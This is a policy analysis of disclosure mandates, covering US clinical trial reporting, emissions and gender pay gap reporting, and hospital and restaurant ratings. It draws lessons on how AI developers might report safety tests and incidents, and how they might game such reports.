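Clinical trials in the United States show how poorly a reporting deadline can work when enforcement is weak. Since 2008, many of the organisations that run trials have had a legal duty to publish their results within a year. The law allows heavy daily fines, but the government does not appear to have ever imposed one. These organisations are much less punctual than the companies that tested self-driving cars in California, all of which filed their reports by the January 2025 deadline.

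### Which trials must report, and what

Congress created the duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. It covers trials that test a treatment on people if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product and the trial has a link to the United States, such as an American site. The law exempts feasibility studies of medical devices and Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies of a drug's safety and dose. Robert Califf, then the head of the FDA, wrote that less than 15% of the nearly half a million registered trials appeared to fall under the law (Califf, in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*).

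The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, must register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry names the treatment and the outcomes the researchers plan to measure. The primary outcome is the one that matters most to the trial's purpose, such as the share of patients alive after two years. Within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, the sponsor must post tables showing how many people took part, the result for each planned outcome and the harms participants suffered. It must also post the trial's protocol and statistical plan, but it does not have to write a journal article.

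A regulation known as the final rule, in force since January 2017, clarified which trials the Act covers and extended the reporting duty to products the FDA has not approved. Sponsors can still delay posting results in some circumstances, for example with an extension for good cause.

The maximum fine began at $10,000 a day and has risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A year of fines at that rate would total $5.4 million. However, daily fines start only if the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a formal notice, according to an FDA presentation. A sponsor that is three years late but posts its results a week after the notice owes no daily fines, so the penalty punishes ignoring the regulator more than missing the deadline.

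### How many trials report on time

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Only 13.4% had posted results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) did the same check for trials under the final rule and found that 40.9% had reported on time.

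More recent counts are less detailed. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates that about 60% of trials missed the deadline and more than 30% still had not reported results. An internal FDA analysis (2026) put the share without reported results at 29.6%.

European Commission guidelines also required sponsors to post results on the EU's register within a year of completing most trials. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for about half of the trials that were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for 11%.

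| Count | Trials due | Reported within a year | Reported by the time of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, US trials that ended in 2008–2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, US, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Ramachandran and colleagues, US, 2021 | Not given | About 40% | Under 70% |
| FDA, US, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |
| Goldacre and colleagues, EU, January 2018 | 7,274 | Not given | 49.5% |

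The American figures exaggerate the improvement, because Anderson and colleagues counted many trials that did not yet have to report. From a manual check of a sample, they estimated that these made up 45% of industry-funded trials and less than 10% of the others, which implies about a third overall. At most about 20% of the trials required to report therefore did so on time, even if every on-time report came from one of them. The on-time rate among trials required to report thus at least doubled after the final rule.

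The government achieved this without fining anyone. The rule's clearer wording probably helped, but at about the same time the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, also began to require results from the trials it paid for. George Tidmarsh, who later became head of the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a study that found improvement after the rule, particularly in NIH-funded trials (Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*). This suggests that researchers are more likely to report results when they will need the same funder again.

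Progress then stopped, with on-time reporting staying between about 38% and 41% from 2018 to 2022. The share of trials with no results at all has fallen slightly, but this could happen even if sponsors had not improved, because older trials have had longer to report. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose which period or mix of trials its 29.6% figure covers.

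Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, blames companies that suppress unfavourable results to protect their share price. This is surely part of the explanation, but universities have no share price, and Tidmarsh reports that large companies generally do better than academic medical centres. He suggests this is because the companies have departments for regulatory paperwork. Frontier AI developers can afford such departments too, so they would probably file on time more often than universities do, but they also have more reason to hide a bad result.

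### Trials that the law does not cover

Measuring the law's effect requires knowing how many sponsors would have reported without it, and trials outside the law give a rough idea. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, about nine in ten of the trials the universities had completed more than 13 months earlier had no results on the American site. Only four of those trials fell under the American law. The law looks very effective by comparison, but the comparison is unfair to the universities, which may have published their results in journals or on the European register.

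*FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* compares trials completed before the Act with later trials inside and outside its scope. Only 6 of the 44 earlier trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. However, the site did not accept results until 2008, so their sponsors would have had to go back to trials they had finished years before.

Posting results without a legal duty is fairly common. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that nearly half of the completed randomised trials with posted results seemed to fall outside the law. But if the law covers less than 15% of registered trials and these supply just over half of the posted results, a covered trial is about six times as likely to have results as an exempt one. That estimate is probably a good deal too high, because the law covers a larger share of completed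 randomised trials than of all registered studies. The law very likely increased reporting, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Why sponsors can ignore the deadline

The FDA normally begins by sending a sponsor a preliminary notice, which warns about missing results. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can send a formal notice and then seek a fine. It sent 232 preliminary notices over 13 years and has sent eight formal ones since 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* (April 2026). The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties shows no fine against any of the eight. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

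More than 3,000 trials appeared to lack the required results in March 2026, so a sponsor that misses the deadline has little reason to expect a letter, let alone a fine.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year. The FDA (2024) refused, for reasons that would apply to many regulators. No software can reliably identify the trials that the law covers, so staff have to check each one by hand, sometimes against confidential files. To impose a fine, the agency must prove its case, the sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, and two rounds of appeal may follow. The FDA also has limited resources for enforcement, and it prioritizes this work and other tasks, such as evaluating inspection reports, by their likely effect on public health.

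The agency's choice is defensible for any single trial, but it harms the system as a whole because sponsors can see that nobody pays a fine. Similarly, the penalties of up to $1 million under California's frontier AI law will deter few developers if the Attorney General never seeks one.

### Letters and public lists

The letters work well on sponsors that receive them. Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain all 58 preliminary notices sent from 2013 to April 2021, 57 of which concerned missing results. More than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported by August 2021, in a median of about three weeks. All three sponsors that had received formal notices by then posted their results within a month. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have reported anyway, but it is unlikely that so many late sponsors reported within weeks of a notice by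 coincidence.

Letters cost little and need no court action, but the FDA had sent too few to change the national reporting rate much. On 30 March 2026, it sent a much larger batch, reminding more than 2,200 companies and researchers about some 3,000 trials. If nine in ten complied, about 2,700 trials would gain results. The response may well be weaker, because these messages came before the formal enforcement process and asked for voluntary compliance.

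Public naming has a less impressive record. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists late trials by sponsor, ranks the sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. Ben Goldacre, one of its creators, had made the case for such audits in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015). The tracker went online in early 2018, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found no improvement in compliance after July of that year.

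Direct pressure may work better than a list. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines says reporting improved at universities it had contacted (UAEM), though some may have been improving already. The group also persuaded the FDA to publish its preliminary notices, which the agency has done since December 2023.

### Registration and switched outcomes

Outsiders can identify late sponsors only because trials are registered. If a company could run a trial without announcing it, nobody would notice that the results were missing. The register gives each trial a completion date, and results are due a year later, so the Bennett Institute can use software to identify sponsors that are probably late.

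Registration also lets readers check whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Without that check, researchers can report whichever outcome looks best. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its maker measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An article that reports only that outcome would make the drug look effective.

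Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found signs that declaring outcomes in advance reduces this problem in large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Newer treatments may also have had less room for improvement, but that alone can't easily explain a fall from 57% to 8%.

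Researchers still switch outcomes when journals do not check the register. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registry entries or protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added more than five outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Registration had made the switching visible, but when the team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, the journals published only 23.

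Late registration weakens the check further. The law lets sponsors register up to three weeks after enrolling the first participant, and many academics do not register beforehand. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64% of 1,091 trials were registered in advance.

A registry entry can be more complete than the journal article when the registry requires specific information. Since the final rule, sponsors have had to fill in a table of deaths from any cause. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the registry entries for all ten published hay fever trials completed after the rule included this information, but only four of the matching articles did. Before the rule, the articles had covered deaths more often than the registry. Ten trials is a very small sample, but the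 change is what one would expect from a compulsory field.

Sponsors report less where they have more choice. Only half of the completed trials in the study of posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a test of significance for the first primary outcome. Significant results seemed much rarer among the trials that gave neither, so a reader who relied on the stated estimates would get too favourable a picture. A regulator that checked only whether sponsors had posted something would miss these omissions.

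### Declaring model tests in advance

AI developers could borrow the practice of declaring tests before running them. For example, a developer could announce that it will run the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench on its next model with the safeguards off, allow ten attempts at each, and treat success on half of the exercises as a reason for stronger security. Its later report would have to give a result for every declared test or explain why there is none. Readers would notice any gap, and the developer could not quietly change the number of attempts or the threshold after seeing the score.

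A rule that tests must be declared in advance is easier to abuse in AI than in medicine. A drug company cannot learn how a trial will turn out before it enrols patients, but a developer can run many tests privately in a day and then declare the ones whose results it likes. Requiring the declaration before the developer finishes training the model would make this harder, though developers also test unfinished versions.

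The bigger obstacle is that AI tests go out of date within months. Two-year survival still matters when a two-year clinical trial ends, but a hacking test that distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones in January may be too easy for all of them by June. Its questions may also leak into training data, or researchers may discover a danger that none of the required tests covers. If a law fixed those tests for a year, developers would spend the later months reporting scores that were no longer useful.

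Trial sponsors can amend their registry entries, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions. Developers could likewise add and drop tests, giving a date and a reason for each change. But a developer that drops a test as obsolete may really be dropping it because the model did badly, so it should still have to publish any result it already has.

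## Greenhouse-gas and pay-gap figures, and whether published comparison changes behaviour

Declaring tests in advance would make an AI developer's report harder to manipulate, but rivals could still declare different tests. Greenhouse-gas and gender pay gap mandates leave companies much less choice, because every company covered calculates the same yearly figure by a common method. These mandates are therefore a better test of whether comparison itself changes what companies do. Comparison appears to have a moderate effect, although companies sometimes improve the figure in ways lawmakers probably did not want.

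### How American facilities report their emissions

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large industrial sites to measure their emissions since 2010 and report them each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it does not limit emissions. The usual threshold is 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide, or other gases with the same warming effect, which is about as much as 2,200 homes produce through their energy use. In 2010 the programme covered over 6,200 sites that produced roughly half of American emissions, according to Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023).

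The EPA prescribes four tiers of methods for calculating emissions from burning fuel, and facilities must use the higher tiers for larger boilers and furnaces. In the lowest tier, a facility multiplies the fuel it burned by standard factors. The US Energy Information Administration's factors are 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of heat (mmBtu) for natural gas and 228.6 pounds for anthracite coal. A plant that uses 1 million mmBtu a year therefore emits about 53,000 tonnes if it burns gas and 104,000 if it burns anthracite. In the highest tier, the facility measures its carbon dioxide continuously with equipment that costs $25,000 to $75,000.

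Facilities certify their own reports, and the EPA runs electronic checks on them. The agency can impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but by early 2023 it had taken no enforcement action over the programme. The EPA publishes the figures for each facility, and often for each boiler or furnace, on an online map and in spreadsheets.

The programme may not last. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) explains that in September 2025 the agency proposed permanently ending the reporting duty for 46 categories of emission source. Only some oil and gas operations would still have to report, and not until 2034. According to a comment from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, which opposes the cut, the agency argues that it has not used most of the information in its other work under the Clean Air Act. The programme's main purpose was to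 prepare for a carbon price or emissions limits that never came. AI reporting laws could face the same objection if the later rules they are meant to inform are never made.

The EPA has not yet finalised the proposal, so the duty remains in force. But the agency has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 data, now 10 March 2027, and two environmental groups sued over the second delay in October, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) reports that some businesses want to keep the programme and told the EPA that it helps them comply with foreign governments' rules and show that American firms have low carbon intensity.

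### Did emissions fall?

Most studies of these mandates use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies that had to report with the change over the same period at similar companies that did not. If emissions fell by 10% at the reporting companies and by 3% at the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the mandate.

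Tomar applied this method to industrial facilities, and *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) applied it to power plants. Downar and colleagues (2021) studied a British mandate that began in 2013, and *Different rays of sunlight* (Matisoff, 2013) studied mandates in American states.

| Study | Who had to report | Comparison group | Estimated effect | Main threat to the result |
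|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar | US industrial facilities | Canadian facilities, which already reported publicly | Emissions fell by 7.9% | Other changes that affected only one country |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants in the federal programme | Exempt US power plants | Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% | Cheap gas, which may have helped large plants more |
| Downar and colleagues | Listed companies incorporated in the UK | Other European companies | Emissions fell by about 8% | Other British climate policies |
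| Matisoff | Power plants under state mandates | Similar firms outside the mandates | No effect found | The study may have missed a small effect |

Tomar's data run from 2010 to 2013, and the EPA first published the American figures in January 2012. Emissions in the two countries had changed by similar amounts from 2010 to 2011. One year is a short test, so Tomar also used carbon monoxide records to estimate earlier American emissions and found roughly parallel trends back to 2008. He also adjusted for regional natural gas prices, which matter because fracking had made gas cheap in the United States. Facilities don't seem to have cut emissions just by producing less, since emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7%. Moving production abroad is also an unlikely explanation, because the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are expensive to ship.

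Cheap gas is a bigger problem for the power plant study. Plants that had to report were more likely than exempt ones to change their main fuel, especially if they had burned coal or oil. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, and that cheap gas gives a coal plant just above it no more reason to switch than one just below it. That argument works for plants near the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of all sizes. A large coal plant may have more to gain from switching than a small oil-fired generator, whether or not it reports.

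Downar and colleagues found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins, so the cuts do not seem to have been very expensive. Any study of that mandate has to separate its effect from that of the carbon tax Britain introduced on power stations' fuel in April 2013.

Matisoff's result, as Yang and colleagues report it, shows that a mandate can have no visible effect. State programmes probably attracted less attention than a national one.

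### Moving emissions to plants that do not report

A company can improve its published figures without reducing its total emissions by shifting emissions from plants that report to plants that are exempt. Yang and colleagues found signs that power companies did something like this. Emissions per unit of electricity fell at reporting plants but not across whole companies. At exempt plants belonging to companies that also had reporting plants, emissions per unit rose by 25% or 56%, depending on the statistical model. In the abstract of the later journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang again report that the reduction does not hold at company level.

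This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. About 93% of the 744 yearly company observations come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 for comparison. The 25% estimate is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The study measures emissions per unit of electricity, which can rise at a small plant that runs in short, inefficient bursts, even if the company has not moved any production there.

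Displacement would also inflate the 7% estimate, because it would make the exempt plants in the comparison group dirtier. When Yang and colleagues left out exempt plants owned by reporting companies, the estimated reduction was still 6.4%. The reporting plants therefore probably became cleaner, even if their owners' total emissions did not fall.

Companies could also move emissions to their suppliers. In *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a conference paper covering many countries, Tan, Luo and Su find that supply-chain emissions fell after mandates too. This is evidence against such a shift, though supply-chain figures are often companies' own rough estimates.

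### Britain's gender pay gap reports

Since 2017, Britain has required employers with at least 250 employees to publish their gender pay gap every year:

gender pay gap = (men's hourly pay − women's hourly pay) ÷ men's hourly pay × 100

Employers calculate the gender pay gap using both mean and median pay. They also publish the gap in bonuses and the share of women in each quarter of their pay scale. A government website lists all the results. More than 10,000 employers reported in the first year, and compliance was close to universal.

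The formula does not measure whether women receive equal pay for the same job. Suppose an airline employs 800 men and 200 women as pilots at £60 an hour, and 200 men and 800 women as cabin crew at £15. Men earn £51 on average and women £24, a gap of 53%, even though men and women in the same job earn the same. If the airline hires another company to supply the cabin crew, its gap falls to zero without any woman earning more. Outsourcing can thus lower a reported pay gap, as using an exempt power plant can lower reported emissions.

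Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared firms on either side of the 250-employee threshold before and after the mandate. They found that the mandate closed about 19% of the gender pay gap, which would reduce a 15% gap to about 12%. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, not because women's pay rose.

This was probably the cheapest way for employers to narrow the gap. If men earn £20 an hour and women £17, an employer can cut the gap from 15% to 12% by paying women £17.60, or by letting inflation reduce the real value of men's pay to about £19.30. The mandate made pay more equal but does not seem to have made women better off, so whether it succeeded depends on which of the two its supporters wanted.

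The main weakness of this result is that firms just below the threshold may have responded too, because they compete for the same staff and may soon grow large enough to report. If so, the true effect would be larger than the estimate. The result also may not apply to the biggest employers, whose figures attract far more press coverage.

### Why companies respond

A published figure can change a company's behaviour in three ways. Managers may discover that their rivals do better, which economists call benchmarking. Outsiders may put pressure on the company. Or the company may learn something by measuring what it had not measured before.

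Tomar makes the best case for benchmarking. In January 2012, American managers could see how their plants' emissions had compared with rivals' in 2010, but the 2011 figures were not yet public. Plants with high 2010 emissions for their industry and state made larger cuts during 2012. Their relative emissions in 2011, though more recent, did not predict cuts. Publication therefore seems to have mattered, but outsiders saw the same data, so this test alone cannot show whether the cuts came from benchmarking or outside pressure.

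Other evidence points more directly to managers. Facilities owned by companies that regularly look up their rivals' financial filings cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than others did. That estimate comes from a large dataset that often misidentifies the company; a smaller, more accurate one gave a similar but statistically insignificant result. Facilities' industrial processes also became 6.3% more similar to those of their cleaner peers and 3.4% less similar to those of their dirtier ones. Tomar had no Canadian data on processes to compare this with. In Britain, companies that had already disclosed their emissions voluntarily made further cuts after the mandate, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite. Their own figures were already public, so the main new information was probably their rivals' figures.

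The evidence on outside pressure is mixed. Yang and colleagues found a reduction of 9.9% at power plants owned by listed companies and 6% at other plants, and they attribute the difference to shareholders. That difference was not statistically significant when they tested it directly, though the difference for companies in the S&P 500 share index was. Tomar found larger cuts at industrial facilities whose owners were not listed, and no clear stock market reaction to the figures. When the EPA proposed the programme, none of the 766 letters it received about fuel burning came from investors.

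Politicians may have had more influence. Facilities in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut emissions by 5.1% more, which suggests that managers hoped to avoid stricter rules. Fear of legislation may have motivated them to improve, and benchmarking may have shown them where they could. Blundell and colleagues found that the pay gap seemed to narrow most at employers that faced more public scrutiny.

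Measurement alone is the explanation for the emissions cuts with the weakest support. American facilities measured their emissions and reported them privately for two years before the EPA published any of the data, and Tomar found no significant reduction in that period, though his estimate is imprecise and consistent with a fall of about 3%. Measurement also cannot explain the cuts at power plants, because the government already collected and published their emissions data in a less convenient form.

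Denmark and Austria required employers to give pay reports to their staff but not to publish them. Denmark's rule covered firms with at least 35 employees, and Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) found that the pay gap shrank by about 13%, again mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. In Austria, where staff had to keep the reports confidential, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023) found no effect on the gap. Denmark's result may have come more from employee pressure than from measurement, so it gives regulators little reason to expect private reports to be enough.

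### What AI developers would need in order to compare themselves

Benchmarking requires comparable rivals. The federal emissions programme had thousands of facilities, so Tomar could compare a cement plant with others in its state. Only a handful of companies currently train frontier models, and they differ in their products, customers and willingness to release model weights. With so few developers, a researcher could not reliably detect an effect of 8%. A comparison group would also be hard to find, because a report that a developer publishes in California can be read anywhere in the world.

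AI also has no standard unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a developer reports that attacks on its safeguards now succeed 4% of the time instead of 8%, the safeguards have improved only if the attackers were as skilled and tried as hard as before. A rival's 4% may come from much weaker attacks. A manager, by contrast, can use emissions per unit of output to see which plants are worth copying.

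Managers may also need more than a headline figure. Tomar thinks benchmarking worked partly because the American data covered individual boilers and processes, so engineers could look for the causes of a rival's lower emissions. Manufacturers had objected to reporting this much detail, arguing that it would be costly and would reveal commercial information. A comparable AI report would list a developer's safeguards and how much each one reduces successful attacks. Unlike cement makers, developers could object that some of those details would help attackers.

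Displacement would be easy in AI too. A developer could keep its riskiest work in models that it uses only internally, whose risk summaries California does not publish, or train a specialised model using slightly less computing power than the legal threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend disclosure rules without thresholds for this reason. Applying such rules to every small AI company would be excessive, but a legislature could keep the threshold to decide which companies must report and require those companies to report on all their models that pose a serious risk.

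## Hospital, nursing-home and restaurant ratings that compare unlike providers

A 5% death rate could be excellent at one hospital and alarming at another, because some hospitals treat much sicker patients. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, is the same at every power plant. American health officials have published hospital ratings since the 1980s, and statisticians can adjust them for how sick each hospital's patients are. This works fairly well until hospitals start choosing patients to improve their ratings.

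### How case-mix adjustment works

Case-mix adjustment corrects a provider's results for the difficulty of its cases. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900, of whom 9 die (1%) | 250, of whom 2 die (0.8%) |
| High-risk patients | 100, of whom 10 die (10%) | 750, of whom 60 die (8%) |
| All patients | 19 die (1.9%) | 62 die (6.2%) |
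| Death rate on an equal mix | 5.5% | 4.4% |

Hospital B's overall death rate is more than three times as high as A's, yet low-risk and high-risk patients each die less often at B. An analyst can show this with a single adjusted rate for each hospital, calculated by applying its death rates to the same hypothetical group of patients, half of them high-risk. A's adjusted rate is 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%, and B's is 4.4%, the average of 0.8% and 8%.

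Patients differ in many ways, so analysts usually compare a hospital's deaths with the number a statistical model predicts for patients like its own. Across both hospitals, 0.96% of low-risk patients and 8.2% of high-risk patients die. At those rates, A would have about 17 deaths and B about 64. A had 19 deaths, 13% more than expected, and B had 62, 3% fewer than expected.

An AI developer's case mix includes its users, the tools its models can operate, how people get access and the languages they use. If one developer serves schoolchildren through a chat window and another gives security firms a model that runs code, the second will probably have more harmful incidents per million conversations, even with better safeguards. Comparing coding agents only with other coding agents would be fairer, but it requires developers to record which kind of use each incident came from.

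### How a hospital can beat the adjustment

Analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in their records. Suppose hospital A has 100 patients who are recorded only as high-risk, but 20 of them have unusually severe diabetes. Of those 20, 30% die, compared with 5% of the other 80. If A turns the 20 away, its death rate for high-risk patients falls from 10% to 5%, and its adjusted rate falls from 5.5% to 3%. A then ranks above B, although its care has not improved.

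*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons why hospitals might avoid sick patients. A weak hospital may do almost as well as a good one with healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy people makes its weakness hard to detect. Surgeons may also fear bad luck. A surgeon whose true death rate is 2% has about a 5% chance of losing at least five of 100 patients, and would then look at least two and a half times as dangerous as they are. Sick patients' results are harder to predict, so a cautious surgeon might refuse them even if the adjustment for how sick they are is right on average.

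### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues studied elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

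Besides bypass patients, the economists followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million people. Surgeons can turn away most bypass candidates, but a heart attack is an emergency, and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive. The report cards therefore could not easily change who was in this group. To measure how sick patients already were, the economists used what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year.

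By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4–5% less sick relative to those in other states. Heart attack patients did not, so surgeons seem to have started choosing healthier patients. The table shows the estimated effects on heart attack patients in the year after they arrived at the hospital.

| Outcome | No hospital stay in the previous year | Hospital stay in the previous year |
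|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | Up by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points | Almost no change |
| Returned with heart failure | Down by 0.2 points | Up by about 2 points |
| Had another heart attack | Down by 0.1 points | Up by about half a point |
| Died | No clear change | Up by 0.8 points in one analysis, no clear change in another |
| Hospital spending | Up by about 3% | Up by 5–6% |

Healthier patients had more operations but gained little from them. Sicker patients did worse, and their care cost more. They had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery with a balloon. The increase in heart failure is large, since only 9.4% of all heart attack patients returned to the hospital with it.

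One apparent benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, received sicker heart attack patients than before. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

### The dispute over the report cards

Earlier studies had concluded that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among bypass patients fell. Other researchers found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and highly rated ones gained market share.

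When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, they also found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, or roughly a tenth. They attribute this to surgeons choosing healthier patients, but patients became only 4–5% less sick as measured by past spending. Surgeons may have selected patients on signs that past spending does not capture, or some hospitals may really have improved.

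In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for a bypass, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys, however, found that report cards had little effect on decisions. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) describes a later study by Chen and Meinecke, which found both selection of healthier patients and better care when report cards were public. Publication can evidently cause both, so whether patients benefit depends on which effect is larger.

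The harm to sicker patients is harder to explain than the selection. These patients had about as many bypasses as before, so fewer bypasses cannot explain it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays, fewer angioplasties and other changes they could not observe were responsible. Something else that changed in the two states in the early 1990s may have caused the harm, but the researchers also found the harm when they compared the two states with only three neighbouring states, and when they allowed for a separate trend. The rise in spending was not statistically significant in the comparison with neighbours. The data also end too soon to show whether poor surgeons eventually improved or stopped operating.

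Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of only those who have a particular operation, because a hospital can't then improve its figures by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and the economists found no robust evidence that hospitals there selected patients. But those states' reports used less detailed records, so hospitals may have paid less attention to them.

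An AI developer could also lower its incident rate by selecting its cases, for example by blocking languages in which its safeguards are weak or banning security researchers whose legitimate requests look dangerous. Some of the people with the most to gain from the model would then lose access. A report that counted refused requests and rejected customers would reveal this selection. Some selection would be useful, though, if it moved risky work to the developers with the strongest safeguards.

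### What nursing homes neglected

A rating can also change how a provider treats the people it accepts. The federal Nursing Home Quality Initiative published nursing homes' results on selected measures of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. There was no evidence that they had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they probably moved effort from one kind of care to another.

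Economists call this a multitasking problem. If a government publishes how many residents have bedsores but not how often staff help them walk, a manager can improve the home's rating by moving nurses' time from helping residents walk to bedsore care. Lu also found that demand for places began to respond to the published measures, so managers had an incentive to do this.

In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to disclosure as strongly as for-profit ones, improving on the disclosed measures while care got worse on those disclosed less.

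A law that required AI developers to report results from a fixed list of tests on hacking and biological weapons would leave out many other qualities, such as whether a model tells the truth, how it treats a distressed person over several weeks of conversation, and whether its safeguards work in Swahili. A developer would have reason to move its safety researchers to the listed tests. Its reported results could then improve every year while its models became worse in other ways.

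### Self-reported ratings and predictable inspections

The federal government also rates nursing homes from one to five stars, and has based the ratings partly on figures the homes supply. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of inaccurate self-reporting in the industry, examined whether a lack of improvement came from insufficient or ineffective hiring, and found little evidence for either. It describes false reporting as a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it.

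Inspections remove the need to trust a nursing home's own figures. Inspectors arrive without notice, but homes can roughly predict when the next visit is due and prepare for it. Chen and Dillender found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that homes used more and better staff around inspections, admitted fewer residents and temporarily discharged more of them. Nearly all these responses stopped as soon as the inspection ended, according to the paper's revised version. The ratings therefore probably misstate everyday quality of care, but they still predict which homes are better.

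This makes sense if most homes prepare to a similar extent. Suppose two homes would score 50 and 70 on an ordinary day, but each gains 15 points by preparing for the inspection, so they receive 65 and 85. A family would still choose the better home, but a regulator that considers anything below 60 unsafe would fail to identify the worse one.

Tests of AI developers could have the same weakness if the companies know roughly when to expect them. A company might watch its agents more closely during the weeks of an outside evaluation and less closely afterwards. The results could still help a customer choose between two companies, but would be a poor guide to whether either company's everyday controls were adequate.

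### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades were once among the best evidence that mandatory disclosure works. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded by requiring restaurants to display grade cards in their windows from January 1998, although cities within the county could decide whether to adopt the requirement.

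*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant with an A also earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Scores could have risen because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%, which suggested that the food was safer.

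Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study was published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the study's illness result in 61% of the debates they identified. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, treated restaurant grading as a model policy based only on the Los Angeles evidence.

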